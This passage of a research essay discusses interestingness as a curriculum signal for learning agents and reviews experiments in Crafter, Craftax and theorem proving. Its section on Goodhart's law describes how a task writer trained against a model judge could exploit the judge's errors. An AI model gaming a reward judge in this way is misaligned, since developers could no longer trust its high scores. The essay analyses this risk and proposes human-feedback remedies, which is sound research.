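They therefore also tested the idea at a practical scale by running every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, with a limit of 100,000 steps per program. The largest experiment covered about 2.3 billion programs. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last breakthrough increased.

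How much progress to expect depends on what kinds of objects the world contains. One assumption is that random typing produces each string directly, and a second is that it produces a program that prints the string. The second predicts about $d(d-1)/4$ times as much progress as the first, where $d$ is the gap between the current description length and $t$. For a gap of 21 bits, that is a factor of 105. A third assumption, which also penalises slow programs, predicts almost no further progress, although the decline was milder in the experiments. *Position: Interestingness is an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, a shorter version of the argument, describes the predictability of progress as highly sensitive to the distribution of objects.

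The theorem gives the recency of progress far more weight than its size, whereas curricula such as Kanitscheider and colleagues' give the most practice to the tasks with the largest recent change. Applying the theorem to agents requires some caution because it describes further work on a fixed string, while an agent keeps learning other things. For a long time, agents in Craftax made no progress on holding 64 wood, but they began to succeed after practising smaller amounts. A curriculum that dropped every stalled task might have dropped this one before the agents were ready.

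### What human judgment could add

Zhang and colleagues consider an agent that can already handle delicate objects but tries many times to peel an egg without earning any reward. Its learning progress is zero, so a statistical curriculum would treat the task as too hard. A foundation model might infer that the agent has most of the necessary skills and just needs more attempts.

Their more fundamental reply is that progress doesn't measure whether something is *worth* learning. A system could make steady compression progress on the timetables of a bus network that closed fifty years ago, because they contain plenty of regularities, but few people would choose them as the next thing for an agent to study. People can often sense that a skill will be useful later without knowing how, as children do when they play.

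In Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theory, an object is most interesting when it shortens the description of other things the system knows, which old timetables would rarely do. This is only a partial answer, because how interesting an object is depends on what the system has already stored. Old timetables might be very useful to a system with a large archive of transport records.

The two positions are also partly compatible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that an experienced system could recognise familiar kinds of objects, such as mathematical proofs, and expect more progress from some kinds than from others. A foundation model could supply these expectations at the start of training, before the agent has any experience, and measured progress could correct them later. Learning would still be the final standard, with human judgment as a first guess about what the agent will learn.

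Evidence is mixed on whether people's sense of what is interesting suits machines. In Crafter, using it helped with numerical repeats and compound tasks, but with synonyms, agents fell well short of the oracle until the prompt explained that the agent knew no language. Herrmann and Schmidhuber examined the outputs of small programs and didn't train agents on tasks chosen by either method, so their experiments don't settle the question.

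### When tasks begin to exploit the judge

Based on Goodhart's law, Zhang and colleagues expect that even a model of interestingness that agreed closely with people could become unreliable in use. If developers train a task writer to produce tasks that the model scores highly, the writer may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, and a high score will no longer indicate an interesting task.

An invented example shows how an agreement test could miss a serious flaw in a judge. The judge and a panel of people evaluate 1,000 mathematics problems and agree on 998, or 99.8%. The other two are long, tangled statements that the judge wrongly calls interesting. A problem-writing system is then trained with the judge's scores as its reward, and it learns to write only tangled statements like those two. The same judge is now wrong about every problem the system produces.

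The danger from Goodhart's law depends on how hard the system optimises for the score. A system that chooses tasks from a fixed list, as OMNI did in Crafter, can exploit only scoring mistakes about those tasks. OMNI-EPIC had a model write new tasks, which allows new mistakes, but nobody trained that model to get higher scores. So neither experiment was a severe test of Goodhart's law.

Bailey and colleagues optimized much harder against their scores, training their problem writer on the guide's scores for up to 200 rounds. The average score started high and stayed high, but this alone is weak evidence that the problems were good, since a writer that had learned to exploit flaws in the guide's scoring would also get high scores. However, the solver kept proving more of the original theorems, so the guide can't have failed completely.

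Agreement between models and people can also fall before any such training takes place. In *A Matter of Interest*, the models' agreement with people didn't carry over to machine-written problems, even though nobody had trained the models that wrote them to please a judge. Mishra and colleagues mapped the embeddings of 360 machine-written problems and a large set of contest problems in two dimensions, and the two kinds mostly occupied different regions. They suggest that this difference may explain the drop in agreement, though the map could partly reflect differences in writing style.

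### Repeated human feedback

Zhang and colleagues propose *open-endedness with human feedback* as a remedy. It borrows from reward models, which are trained to approximate people's preferences. These models work for qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as a good backflip by a simulated robot.

People would check a foundation model's verdicts, and developers would fine-tune it on the corrections. They would repeat this as often as needed to keep the model up to date with new kinds of tasks and any tricks the task writer had found. Feedback could also adapt the model to a particular field.

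Zhang and colleagues proposed this loop but didn't test it, and published tests of it are hard to find. Two studies have tried parts of it. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned small models on people's ratings of English lessons, but only once, and with no task writer trying to exploit the result. Bailey and colleagues came closest to repeated feedback when they revised the guide's prompt during their trial run. But they were the only judges, they stopped revising the prompt before the main experiment, and they didn't compare the revised version with the original. The guide's only extra training taught it to format its answers.

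A proper test would run two copies of the same learning system with initially identical judges. One judge would stay fixed, while people would regularly correct the other. Periodically, a separate group of people would rate new tasks from both systems without knowing which judge had approved them, and at the end both agents would take the same exam. The ratings would show whether the corrections kept the judge's decisions consistent with people's views, and the exam would show whether that helped the agents.

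Those two results could easily differ. Human feedback can correct a judge that has drifted from human opinion, but it can't help where human opinion is a poor guide to what the agent needs. With OMNI's synonyms, for example, people would probably have approved the original verdicts unless told how the agent read its instructions.

### Other explanations for a successful learning test

When agents learn more with a model's scores than without them, the reason may be that the scores favored tasks the agent was able to learn, whether or not they were interesting. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this problem in the kitchen experiment by removing random tasks that required impossible actions, such as picking up the fridge. But a random task could still have up to ten stages. In one example, the agent has to handle a butter knife, a soap bottle and a fork, then put a spatula in a pot and a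 knife in the microwave. GPT-4's suggestions for OMNI included picking up a knife. An agent would master picking up a knife sooner than the longer task, even if people found both equally uninteresting.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* has a better design because it tests its estimates of feasibility and usefulness separately. In the experiments with a single target, every mixed curriculum also spent at least 4 of every 64 task choices on the target, so none could fail just because it never practised the target. An experimenter could replace the estimate of usefulness with an interestingness score and keep the rest of the design.

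Knowledge of the task is harder to separate from interest. Giving objects random names, as in *Lomekwi*, would make that knowledge useless. A less drastic control would give the same model the same description of the game but ask it to choose tasks by a different criterion, such as usefulness. If the agent learned equally well, asking for *interesting* tasks would have added nothing.

Asking for interesting tasks can also make them more varied, and varied practice may help an agent even when no single task is especially worthwhile. The main ablation of OMNI-EPIC couldn't separate the effect of interestingness from that of variety. But variety doesn't guarantee better learning, as the novelty-only reward in *CompassPlay* showed.

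The last problem is the choice of final test. OMNI's kitchen experiment and OMNI-EPIC both counted successes on tasks that the method itself had chosen or written. The Craftax and theorem-proving studies avoided this by fixing their goals in advance.

Using the same results to select a task and to evaluate it creates a subtler bias. *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) measured this in systems that generate their own training tasks. Some tasks look suitable partly because of luck in the model's answers, and selection favours those tasks. With fresh answers, the scores of selected tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points in a system called Agent0 and by 4.1 in another called R-Zero, while scores for targets fixed in advance hardly changed. About half of the tasks Agent0 had accepted no longer met its standard for acceptance.

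Valid tasks didn't reliably produce learning either. In a third system, Skill-SP, 60 of 96 training updates failed to make the correct answers more likely. *Selection Is Not Learning* adds a check after each update to decide whether to keep it. This check reduced the share of harmful updates in every system, but keeping the same fraction at random did not.
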